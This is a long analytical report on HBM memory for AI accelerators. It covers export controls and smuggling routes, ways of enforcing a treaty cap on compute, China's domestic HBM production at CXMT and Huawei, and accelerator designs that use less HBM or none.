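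The controls' effect on the memory makers has changed since 2024. In 2024, Samsung had HBM that it struggled to sell elsewhere, so losing Chinese customers was costly. In 2026, all three big makers can sell everything they produce, so they have little reason to risk an American investigation for Chinese orders. SBS News notes that they have also seen what happened to TSMC, which the US government investigated in 2024 after one of its chips turned up in a Huawei product. The smaller companies further down the supply chain are now the ones tempted to evade the controls.

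### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy is to classify a package by its memory as well as its processor. TechRadar suggests that BIS either count the memory or enforce its existing dominant-function test. Enforcing the test would require guidance on what "dominant" means and some willingness to hold up shipments, but no new rule.

A simple limit on gigabytes would also cover products unrelated to AI. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that some HBM goes into consumer electronics, and the first product to use it, in 2015, was a graphics chip for gamers. The harm would be small today because AI chips use nearly all HBM. But the limit would also cover the H200, so BIS would have to write its own licensing policy into the new rule.

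The ratio of processing speed to memory would be a more precise test. The accelerators compared earlier provide about 4 to 29 TFLOP/s per gigabyte. A nominal processor would provide far less, so BIS could require a license for any package well below that range. Smugglers could respond by using better processors, but these would cost more and bring the package closer to the existing performance limits. Some legitimate designs with a lot of memory and little processing power, perhaps for networking, would need individual approval.

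AI Frontiers recommends that BIS send "red flag" warnings to chipmakers, packaging companies and other vendors about orders that leave the memory easy to remove. It also recommends that BIS investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules. A packaging company is well placed to notice a customer who orders large amounts of the best memory for a processor with no apparent buyers. The warnings would burden legitimate start-ups, which may also have strange designs and no customers yet, and packaging companies, which would have to turn away business. The January 2025 checks could serve as a model, but BIS would have to extend them to weak processors.

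Whistleblower rewards suit this kind of smuggling because it requires a distributor, a designer, a packaging plant, couriers and a workshop, and any of them might talk. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025 with bipartisan support, would let informants report anonymously and pay them out of violators' penalties. Using penalties to fund the rewards would keep the cost to taxpayers low, but informants might wait years for a case to end, and BIS staff would have to sort the useful tips from the rest. AI Frontiers was still urging Congress to authorize such a program in February 2026.

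It was also asking Congress to approve the president's request for $303 million for BIS, 60% more than its budget at the time. For comparison, the increase of roughly $114 million would buy about 28,000 smuggled stacks at the November price.

To prevent another stockpile, AI Frontiers recommends issuing future controls with as little notice as possible, even if some allies have not agreed. BIS had delayed the earlier rule so that companies could work out which of their products it covered. Without such a delay, exporters may break the law by accident or have to recall shipments already on the way. Surprise controls would also strain relations with South Korea, whose companies make most HBM and whose customs officers are best placed to stop it from leaving the country.

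Enforcement has increased, but mostly against people accused of smuggling complete servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. In October, federal agents arrested the head of a California computer company over more than $300 million of servers. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that Taiwan and Malaysia are also stepping up enforcement. Servers are bulky and carry serial numbers that investigators can look up. Loose HBM stacks are much smaller, and customs officers who find one would need equipment and the memory makers' help to learn where it came from.

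### What a cap should do differently

The definition of HBM has held up better than any other part of the rule. BIS defined HBM by its performance, and none of the known schemes relied on passing off HBM stacks as another product. A treaty could define HBM the same way, and would have to update the threshold only if ordinary memory became fast enough to cross it.

A cap should omit the packaging exclusion and count every HBM stack the same way, whether it is loose, in a package or in a server, and whatever processor it is packaged with. American exporters have to identify controlled HBM on their invoices, but not when it is in a package that qualifies for the exclusion, so the memory goes unrecorded on the invoice just when someone is about to divert it. Every package should carry a declaration of the type and number of stacks inside.

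Inspectors also have to keep counting memory stacks after packaging. A packaging plant that made decoys could pass a stock balance, because every stack that came in would leave inside a finished chip. BIS expected its license exception to produce only about ten reports of mismatched counts a year, and the decoy trade would not have added to them. Inspectors would need to know who bought the finished chips and confirm that a sample of them were running. Old accelerators should stay on the register until their memory is destroyed, since brokers have shown that retired chips are worth taking apart.

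Export controls apply when goods cross a border, but much of the suspicious activity took place before the memory reached one. When a distributor sells HBM stacks to a design company in Taiwan, nothing has yet gone to China. A worldwide cap on production would be less vulnerable to smuggling, which changes who owns the stacks but not how many exist. National caps would have the same weakness as export controls, and would need a shared record of sales within and between countries.

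A cap would also make smuggling more profitable by keeping HBM scarce, so the enforcement budget should depend on the black-market price. If smugglers diverted one in every thousand of the 65 million stacks made in a year and sold them for $4,000 each, they would take in about $260 million. Inspectors could treat a sudden rise in the black-market price as a warning that more people are likely to try smuggling.

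Stockpiling is harder to prevent under a treaty than under an export control, because governments can't negotiate a treaty in secret. Companies would have years to buy memory before it took effect, and large amounts can move quickly. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024. Negotiators could remove most of the incentive to stockpile by choosing a starting date in the past and counting all the memory a country had bought since then against its future allowance. This would work only if memory makers opened their sales records back to that date, so before the talks begin, governments should order them to keep those records.

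## Domestic production of HBM in China

At the end of 2026, China's memory industry is large and very profitable, but it still discards most of the HBM it tries to make. Because no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, Chinese buyers pay smugglers about $4,000 a stack. If a Chinese company learns to do so, export controls on memory will become much less effective, and an international cap on AI compute will need Chinese production records as much as Korean ones.

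### What a newcomer has to learn

HBM dies are larger and faster than ordinary DRAM dies, so more of them fail wafer testing. The factory also has to etch the vias, thin the wafers without cracking them, bond the dies without warping the stack, and test the result. A fault at any of these stages can ruin the whole stack. One HBM chip from CXMT, China's biggest DRAM maker, may contain about 3,000 vias, according to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026).

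The same article cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun that only 25% to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks work at first and about 70% of those pass the final tests, which leaves roughly one stack in five. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate about one in four in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report. In their model, 35% of the dies pass the wafer test and 70% of the stacks built from them work.

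In both accounts, stacking is a bigger problem than the dies. That is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis model, in which 65 of every 100 dies fail the wafer test and only about 10 more are lost in stacking. The accounts would be consistent with the model if bad vias cause many of the wafer-test failures.

Taller stacks will be harder to make. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and at that rate only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive. CXMT's overall yield would fall from about 25% to about 20%, even if the extra height caused no new problems.

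SK Hynix's yield is around 70%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, but the Korean companies had trouble with yields too. In 2024, after SK Hynix had begun delivering HBM3E, TrendForce relayed a report that the through-silicon via step alone had a yield of 40% to 60%. Poor yields are normal early in HBM production, so CXMT's will probably improve, though nobody outside the company can say how fast.

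### CXMT and the smaller makers

CXMT has plenty of factories and money. It runs two factories in Hefei and one in Beijing, each making around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The factories it is building or planning could take the total past 600,000 wafers a month. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier.

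Very little of this capacity goes to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect HBM to take about 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, and its stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, with only 20% to 30% of the chips usable. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT was going ahead because the designers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere, and several designers had already raised their prices by 20% to 50%.

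CXMT is also building a $2.5 billion plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware reports its capacity as 30,000 "units" a month. These are more likely wafers than stacks, since 30,000 matches the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2026. If they were stacks, a year's output would equip only 45,000 eight-stack accelerators, a poor return on the investment.

The other Chinese efforts are smaller. Since early 2024, XMC, a Wuhan foundry, has been building an HBM line designed to process 3,000 wafers a month, but nobody has confirmed any production. YMTC, the country's main maker of flash storage, is testing ordinary DRAM. SwaySure, which reportedly has Huawei's backing, is building a DRAM line that the analyst Jim Handy doubts could make HBM.

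### Huawei's own memory

Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who makes it. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) lists two types already in use: 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s in the Ascend 950PR, and 144 GB at 4 TB/s in the 950DT. Tom's Hardware reports 112 GB for a card built on the 950PR. The slower type provides less than half the bandwidth of an H100. Huawei's roadmap schedules the Ascend 960 for early 2027, with 288 GB of the company's own memory at 9.6 TB/s.

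Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own Korean memory for the 960DT, which is hard to reconcile with the roadmap. According to Stan, The Information also reported that Chinese makers can't produce enough HBM. Huawei may have a working design but far too few HBM stacks.

Huawei plans to present a new AI memory design at an engineering conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design's interface is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width in the HBM4 standard. UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface* notes that nobody outside the company knows whether Huawei can make the memory economically.

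The design joins whole wafers by hybrid bonding, which needs no solder or copper bumps between dies. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't pick out the good dies first. If 80% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, about a third of the stacks would contain only working dies (0.8^5 = 0.33). If 35% worked, as in the SemiAnalysis model, almost none would. Repair circuits could rescue some stacks, but Huawei would still need a much higher share of working dies than CXMT appears to get for HBM today.

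### The forecasts of 2025

*Mapping China's HBM Advances* (Wang, April 2025) estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind the leaders and expected it to produce HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027. A few months earlier, Wang had estimated a gap of six to eight years. In January 2024, SemiAnalysis had suggested that CXMT could ship HBM3E by mid-2025.

The three-to-four-year forecast has been fairly accurate for first products. SK Hynix began delivering eight-layer HBM3E in March 2024, a little under three years before CXMT's limited production. The gap in performance is longer, because the H100 already used memory comparable to HBM3 in 2022. CXMT's HBM3 was delayed to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, and Wang and colleagues think the company may skip it. But the date of a first product is little help in estimating how many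 accelerators China can build, which matters more for a cap.

### How many accelerators the memory could supply

In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. The estimate assumes eight stacks per accelerator and that 70% of packaged accelerators work:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500

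This estimate holds only if "dies" means finished stacks. If it meant individual memory dies, 7 million would make at most 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators. The 70% figure also covers only packaging, so the estimate assumes that the 7 million already excludes CXMT's losses in making the memory. It also assumes eight stacks per accelerator, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which uses older memory. An H100 uses five, and at that number the same 7 million stacks would supply 980,000 accelerators.

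The table below uses the wafer estimates as a check. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a wafer has room for about 88 stacks of 16 GB. HBM takes more than two quarters to go from blank wafer to finished product, so the table assumes a six-month delay. It also assumes steady growth between the SemiAnalysis year-end figures and, as before, eight stacks per accelerator and 70% packaging yield.

| Year finished | CXMT wafers started in time | Accelerators at 25% memory yield | At 50% | At 70% |
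|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98,000 | 190,000 | 380,000 | 530,000 |
| 2027 | 360,000 | 690,000 | 1.4 million | 1.9 million |
| 2028 | 690,000 | 1.3 million | 2.7 million | 3.7 million |

On these assumptions, CXMT would have needed a memory yield above 80%, higher than SK Hynix's, to make 7 million stacks in 2026. At a 25% yield, it would have made about 2 million. The February estimate covers all Chinese makers, so whoever supplies Huawei could account for part of the difference, but the estimate still seems about a year too early. The table probably overstates CXMT's output too, because CXMT's dies are likely less dense than SK Hynix's and the calculation ignores partial dies at the wafer's edge.

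Foreign companies will keep making most of the world's HBM for at least two more years. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2028. If its yield were still 25% and its rivals' were 70%, it would produce less than 5% of the stacks. Even that share could supply a lot of computing power, because by 2028 CXMT could be finishing more stacks each year than Chinese companies stockpiled before the US export controls.

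### The controls on memory-making machines

To slow China's own HBM production, the December 2024 export controls also covered equipment. They apply to foreign-made tools that contain even one chip made with American technology, which includes nearly every advanced tool made outside China. But they exempt companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar export rules. AI Frontiers calls this exemption one of the biggest gaps, because informal agreements with those countries still allow sales of older immersion lithography machines.

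Immersion lithography machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. They can't match the resolution of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but a factory can make finer features by exposing and etching the same layer several times. This slows production and causes more defects. CXMT began mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM this way in September 2026, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

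The United States also added 140 companies to its Entity List, whose members need a license to buy American goods, but left out CXMT. Japan had lobbied hard on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that got 45% of its revenue from China. The United States put CXMT on a much narrower list that only stops the US military from doing business with it.

Chinese companies have stockpiled chipmaking machines, as they did with memory. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of such machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. An analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then have trouble expanding production or moving to newer generations.

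The controls also leave out hybrid bonding equipment. This matters little for the HBM CXMT is making now, but a good deal for taller stacks and Huawei's new design. Zafar's *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack* reports that even SK Hynix hasn't published a yield for the method, so governments may still have time to restrict the tools before anyone depends on them. AI Frontiers recommends restricting these tools, along with the instruments that check layer alignment and the plasma tools that separate dies.

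Congress may close the lithography gap first. The MATCH Act would restrict most immersion lithography machines and their servicing, and would give allies eight months to adopt similar rules. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was required agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the act.

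### Do the controls delay China or help it?

The case for delay is clearest in lithography. VietTimes reports that China can make only about five DUV machines a year and had imported 343 from ASML by early 2026. Its imported machines also need regular maintenance, especially when repeated exposures wear them out faster. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that China could approach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if imports continue at the recent rate. Brown thinks cutting off imports could preserve the American lead into the 2030s.

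Critics reply that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers they couldn't have won on merit. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A ban on servicing might even give a Chinese rival access to ASML's machines, and the rival could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. ASML would also lose Chinese sales that help pay for its research.

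Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. It also reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron have long argued that equipment controls help Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. ASML and Tokyo Electron stand to lose sales under such controls, so their argument deserves some suspicion, but Bernstein's figures are consistent with it.

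China's memory program began before the export controls, so the controls can't have started it. The city of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, paid for about 80% of the first phase and kept funding it through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT was making HBM2 in 2024, before the United States restricted HBM. Most of the money for its current expansion comes from the worldwide memory shortage, which has raised the price of ordinary DRAM.

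The ban on buying foreign HBM seems to have created a market for CXMT's version. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. Without the ban, few would want memory that costs more than its foreign equivalent and performs like the previous generation. A ban on chipmaking tools instead limits how much CXMT can make, however many customers it has.

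Controls on HBM and controls on the equipment used to make it therefore work much better together than apart. Banning HBM while letting CXMT buy the machines to make it is close to the worst combination, and the December 2024 exemptions nearly produced it. Tighter equipment controls now would probably delay Chinese HBM by some years, but would lead to a stronger Chinese tool industry later. They would also hurt buyers of other chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and phone and PC makers are counting on new Chinese memory to bring prices down.

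Loosening the controls wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive either. Rhodium Group points out that if the United States sells better chips to China whenever Chinese chips improve, the Chinese government has a further incentive to improve them.

### If China joined an agreement

Each new CXMT production line for HBM weakens export controls. If China joined a treaty and let inspectors in, the line would instead be one more site for them to count. Chinese companies might also be able to buy Korean memory legally again. That would give CXMT a commercial reason to go back to ordinary DRAM, though the Chinese government would surely want to keep some HBM production in case the treaty collapsed.

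CXMT's low yields would make it the hardest of the big makers to audit. Suppose it starts 360,000 HBM wafers in a year, has a true yield of 25% and reports 20%. Both yields are within the range Reuters gives. About 1.6 million stacks would go unreported, enough for about 140,000 working accelerators. The problem would grow as CXMT's yield improved, because moving from 20% to 70% would more than triple its output from the same number of wafers. Inspectors couldn't rely on last year's yield to judge this year's, so they would need to control the scrap from the first day.

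Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make custom HBM that doesn't follow the JEDEC standard. These stacks would not have to contain the serial number that the standard requires, so a treaty should make a readable identifier a condition of production. A definition of HBM based on bandwidth and area, like the American one, would still cover them.

### Could China hide a memory factory?

A secret HBM factory could be fairly small. Supplying 100,000 accelerators a year with eight stacks each would take about 4,300 wafers a month with the losses assumed above, or about 1,500 at SK Hynix's yield. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to have capacity for roughly 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 80 times the higher estimate.

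Building a secret factory from scratch would still be difficult. It would need lithography machines, a supply of gases and chemicals, and experienced engineers, who are scarce even at CXMT. It would also take time. Even XMC's openly built line has been under construction for nearly three years with no confirmed output.

Immersion lithography machines are probably the best thing for inspectors to look for. China has imported roughly 340 of them. If CXMT used them all to make its wafers, each would support about 1,000 wafers a month. Other chipmakers use many of them, so the real figure per machine is higher, and a secret line making 4,300 wafers a month might need four or fewer. Inspectors could reasonably try to find all 340 using ASML's sales and service records. But China also makes five machines a year itself, which is far too few for a national industry but might be enough for one hidden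 line if the machines were good enough. As Chinese toolmakers gain market share, more of the sales records will belong to companies in the country under inspection.

Hiding an HBM line inside a declared factory would be easier than hiding an entire factory. YMTC already runs about 5,000 wafers a month of experimental DRAM in one of two flash memory factories that together make about 200,000 wafers a month. Outside observers couldn't tell whether those DRAM wafers were for phones or HBM. Inspectors inside the factory could, because HBM dies need their own masks and via tools. But they would only have access if the agreement covered flash factories and ordinary DRAM lines as well as declared HBM plants.

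A secret stacking plant would be of little use on its own, since ordinary DRAM dies lack the through-silicon vias needed for stacking. Someone would first have to make HBM dies at a wafer factory and smuggle them out. The stacking plant would be easier to conceal than the wafer factory, because Chinese packaging companies face fewer export controls and a stacking line can share a building with other packaging work.

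Huawei's HBM shows how little outsiders currently know about Chinese production. The company launched a card with its own HBM in March 2026, and by the end of the year analysts still couldn't name the factory that made the memory. Intelligence agencies may know more, and the factory would be harder to keep secret if foreign inspectors were actively looking for it. Still, an opening declaration from China that left out Huawei's supplier would be incomplete.

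## Building AI chips with less HBM or none

A company that can't get enough HBM can also design accelerators that use less of it. Several such designs were on sale or in testing by the end of 2026. How much they would weaken a cap depends on whether the chips are used to train models or run them, because the two put very different demands on memory.

### How memory limits a chip's speed

An accelerator's useful speed is the lower of two figures:

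useful speed = min( peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte )

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the chip does with each byte it fetches from memory.

Generating text for a single user is the worst case, at roughly one or two operations per byte according to Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM*. If a model uses 100 GB of weights for each token, the chip must reread all 100 GB every time, so the time per token is at least 100 GB divided by the memory bandwidth.

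The table below applies this to two HBM accelerators and three alternatives. Intel's D-series card uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, and has 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth, according to TechRadar's *Behold, Intel plans a 480GB GPU*. Hardwareluxx's *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger* describes an example design by Cadence that would reach 3.1 TB/s with the newer LPDDR6. Four devices of GDDR7 graphics memory supply 500 GB/s, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GDDR7 Tackles Massive-Context AI Inference*. The table includes a hypothetical processor with four times that bandwidth.

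| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Minimum time per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s | 5.2 ms | 192 |
| Nvidia B200 | HBM3E | 8 TB/s | 12.5 ms | 80 |
| Cadence's example design | LPDDR6 | 3.1 TB/s | 32 ms | 31 |
| Hypothetical GDDR processor | GDDR7 | 2 TB/s | 50 ms | 20 |
| Intel D-series | LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 67 ms | 15 |

Serving many users at once makes much better use of each chip, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each user also has a key-value cache, a separate store of data about the conversation so far, which the chip has to read for every token. If each cache takes up 5 GB, generating one token for each of 32 users means reading 260 GB of weights and caches, which takes Rubin at least 13.5 ms and the Intel card at least 173 ms. Total output rises about twelvefold on both, to roughly 2,400 tokens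 per second on Rubin and 185 on the Intel card. Each of the Intel card's users gets about 6 tokens per second, which is near reading speed but slow for a model that generates long reasoning before it answers.

Even with 32 users, memory bandwidth remains the limit. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. A B200 needs about 600 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy in 8-bit work.

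Training easily passes that point, and so does reading a user's prompt, because the chip also processes many tokens at once there, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains. A chip with slow memory can therefore be poor at writing answers but still good at training. Reinforcement learning is a large exception. It needs bandwidth too because, as Patel and colleagues point out, so much of it consists of running the model.

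### Older HBM

Older HBM is the easiest substitute for new HBM. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 461 GB/s for a stack of HBM2E, introduced in 2019, and 2,048 GB/s for a stack of HBM4. Eight HBM2E stacks would supply 3.7 TB/s, slightly more than the five stacks in an H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, many Chinese designers don't need anything newer than HBM3E to build useful systems.

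Older HBM would defeat a cap only if the cap's definition of HBM left it out. If the cap counts every generation, each old stack uses up part of the allowance and provides less bandwidth per gigabyte than a new one. Production outside the agreement, especially by CXMT, is the harder problem.

### Phone and graphics memory

LPDDR and GDDR are harder to deal with because they are ordinary products. A memory specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Best DRAMs For Artificial Intelligence* says that LPDDR, GDDR, ordinary server memory and HBM all use basically the same memory technology. They differ in how the processor accesses the data. LPDDR and GDDR also don't need advanced packaging, so a count of TSMC's CoWoS output wouldn't include them either.

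An accelerator can make up for slow memory by connecting to many modules of it. By Ma and Patterson's figures, 32 LPDDR5 modules would match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. They would use 96 watts instead of 40, but hold 512 GB instead of 48. They would also take up far more space, and their wiring to the processor is difficult to fit on a circuit board.

The memory used in place of HBM is usually cheaper as well. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they expect the two trends to resume. A cap would widen the price gap by making HBM scarcer.

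Two large chip companies have announced accelerators of this kind. Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 GB of LPDDR per card, according to TrendForce, which also reports a concern that LPDDR may not last in hot, constantly busy servers. Intel's D-series, designed for ordinary air-cooled servers, has 480 GB and draws 350 watts. Both companies are selling these accelerators for running models.

Intel's ratings make the card look like a bigger threat to a cap than that marketing suggests. Its 8-bit speed is 1,300 TFLOP/s, about two-thirds of an H100's. That is about 870 operations per byte of memory bandwidth, almost the same ratio as Rubin's. Thirteen Intel cards would therefore match one Rubin in both bandwidth and 8-bit speed without any HBM. They would draw about 4.5 kilowatts before counting servers and cooling, compared with about 2.5 kilowatts for a Rubin including its share of the whole data center.

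In 90 days, about 280 of these cards running at 35% of their rated speed could perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Whether they could sustain 35% depends mainly on how quickly they can exchange data with each other, and Intel did not design the card for that. No one appears to have trained a large model on LPDDR accelerators. Patel and colleagues say that architectures without HBM perform less well. The industry's choices support this claim, but designers made those choices while they could still buy HBM, so the choices are weak evidence of what designers would do under a strict cap.

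Nvidia's experience with GDDR also counts against these substitutes, at least commercially. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, with 128 GB of GDDR7. *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in March that the chip had disappeared from Nvidia's plans. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said the company had pulled it to concentrate on another product but that it was "still a good idea" (Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026). Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* later reported an analyst's forecast that the chip would return in early 2027 with 288 GB of HBM4. If that is right, Nvidia has gone back to HBM during a shortage, even for work that needs relatively little bandwidth.

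China has more reason to accept the disadvantages. CXMT already makes LPDDR5X and LPDDR6, though Tom's Hardware finds no GDDR among its products. At the density given earlier for ordinary DRAM, one wafer could hold at most about 2,600 GB, enough for five 480 GB cards. If CXMT used 10,000 wafers a month for this, about 3% of its capacity, it could equip up to 600,000 cards a year. Their memory would be nearly as fast as that of one chip Huawei sells, the Ascend 950PR, whose 1.6 TB/s is only slightly faster than Intel's LPDDR.

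### Memory on the processor itself

Processors also contain small amounts of SRAM, a type of memory that is much faster than DRAM but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion in December 2025, designs chips that rely on SRAM. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that the Groq 3 chip has 512 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth, several times the bandwidth of a Rubin. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM.

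Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, confirmed the speed on a machine Nvidia supplied. The firm measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, after an input of 100,000 tokens. If the weights took up 31 GB, memory bandwidth alone would have allowed more than a million tokens per second, so something else limited the speed. This fits Davies and colleagues' finding that once memory becomes very fast, the delay in coordinating many chips becomes the main limit.

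The weakness of SRAM-only designs is their small memory capacity. Holding the weights of a model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters in SRAM would take eight racks, or 2,048 Groq chips. Four Rubin GPUs could hold them in HBM. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, estimated that SRAM-only designs can be nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM designs when users don't need high speed. Training would need more memory per parameter. At 16 bytes each, one rack could hold a model of only 8 billion parameters.

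Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, both ended up adding external DRAM. Nvidia says its Groq rack includes 12 TB of ordinary DDR5. That much memory could hold a large model during training, but the chips would have to fetch it at DDR5 speeds.

These chips are also the substitute furthest along in production. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the Groq 3 rack was in full production. Samsung makes the chips on its 4-nanometer process, so a count of TSMC's wafers would miss them. One rack matches the 8-bit speed of about 160 H100s and contains no HBM.

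### Memory stacked directly on the processor

Designers can also put memory directly above or below the processor instead of beside it, so connections run across its whole surface, not just its edges.

The American start-up d-Matrix's Raptor places a processor on top of a custom DRAM die. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each card has 32 GB of memory and 100 TB/s of bandwidth, and that its memory transfers use about a sixth as much energy per bit as moving data into HBM4's base die. The company measured the energy figure on working silicon, but its performance figures are projections. It plans to launch Raptor in 2027 and hasn't announced a price. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* describes the card as unsuited to training very large models, mainly because it has so little memory.

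Heat is another difficulty. DRAM loses data faster when hot, so Raptor has to refresh its memory eight times as often as usual. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a study that simulates large AI systems, cites a finding that overheating can reduce the bandwidth of memory stacked on a GPU to 73% of its rated value.

Chinese companies are pursuing stacked memory partly to escape the HBM controls. DFSX's DF1000 chip has a 16-bit speed of 520 TFLOP/s, about half an H100's, and a memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s, almost twice an H100's, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*. DFSX says it uses only Chinese suppliers and an old 14-nanometer process, and that its software supports training as well as running models. If these claims are true and DFSX can make the chip in quantity, controls on HBM, advanced foundries and EUV machines would not restrict its production.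 But the claims are the company's own, and it hasn't said how many chips it can make.

CXMT may supply memory for designs like this. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, reports that Chinese firms have made several sample chips, but that nobody knows their production yield or whether they can match HBM. A small version, Rockchip's RK1828, is already on sale. Mendoza (2026), in *Forlinx 20-TOPS M.2 AI accelerator supports PCIe cascading for local LLM inference*, reports that it has 5 GB of stacked DRAM and generates about 70 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model in the seller's own test. If the weights take 4 bits each, the memory must be supplying at least 245 GB/s. That is far less bandwidth than a data center accelerator has, but it shows that the method works in a commercial product.

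Samsung and SK Hynix are moving more slowly because, according to Sohail, they don't want to endanger their profits from existing memory. A cap on HBM would remove much of that reluctance, because stacked DRAM outside the cap's definition of HBM would be one of the few ways left to expand their AI business.

Some designs also do part of the arithmetic in or next to the memory so that less data has to move. *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference* (Carvajal, 2026) describes one that puts computing directly under a stack of LPDDR. Qualcomm estimates it will provide six times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM. Samsung claims that LPDDR with built-in arithmetic runs models 2.28 times as fast as ordinary LPDDR, according to another Tom's Hardware report from Hot Chips 2026. Ma and Patterson doubt that arithmetic inside the memory dies will suit large models, because software would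 have to divide each model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB. They think placing the arithmetic on a separate die nearby is more practical.

### Using HBM only where it matters

Designers can also use a smaller amount of HBM more efficiently. The simplest way to divide the work is to read prompts on cheaper GDDR processors and reserve HBM for generating answers, as Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Needs A Mix-And-Match Memory Strategy* recommends. But the savings may be modest. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines to generate text as to read prompts. If all the machines have the same amount of memory, moving prompt reading to GDDR processors would free only about 9% of the HBM.

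Splitting the generation step between two kinds of chip saves more. In one of Nvidia's arrangements, Groq chips hold the weights in SRAM while Rubins keep the users' caches in HBM. In the earlier example with 32 users, this would remove 100 GB of the 260 GB that Rubin reads in each round and let it finish about 60% more rounds. Nvidia claims that, on trillion-parameter models, a Rubin rack paired with a Groq rack produces 35 times as much output per megawatt as its previous generation alone, but part of that gain comes from Rubin. Tom's Hardware reports a target price of $45 per million tokens, so Nvidia seems to be aiming at customers who will pay a lot for speed.

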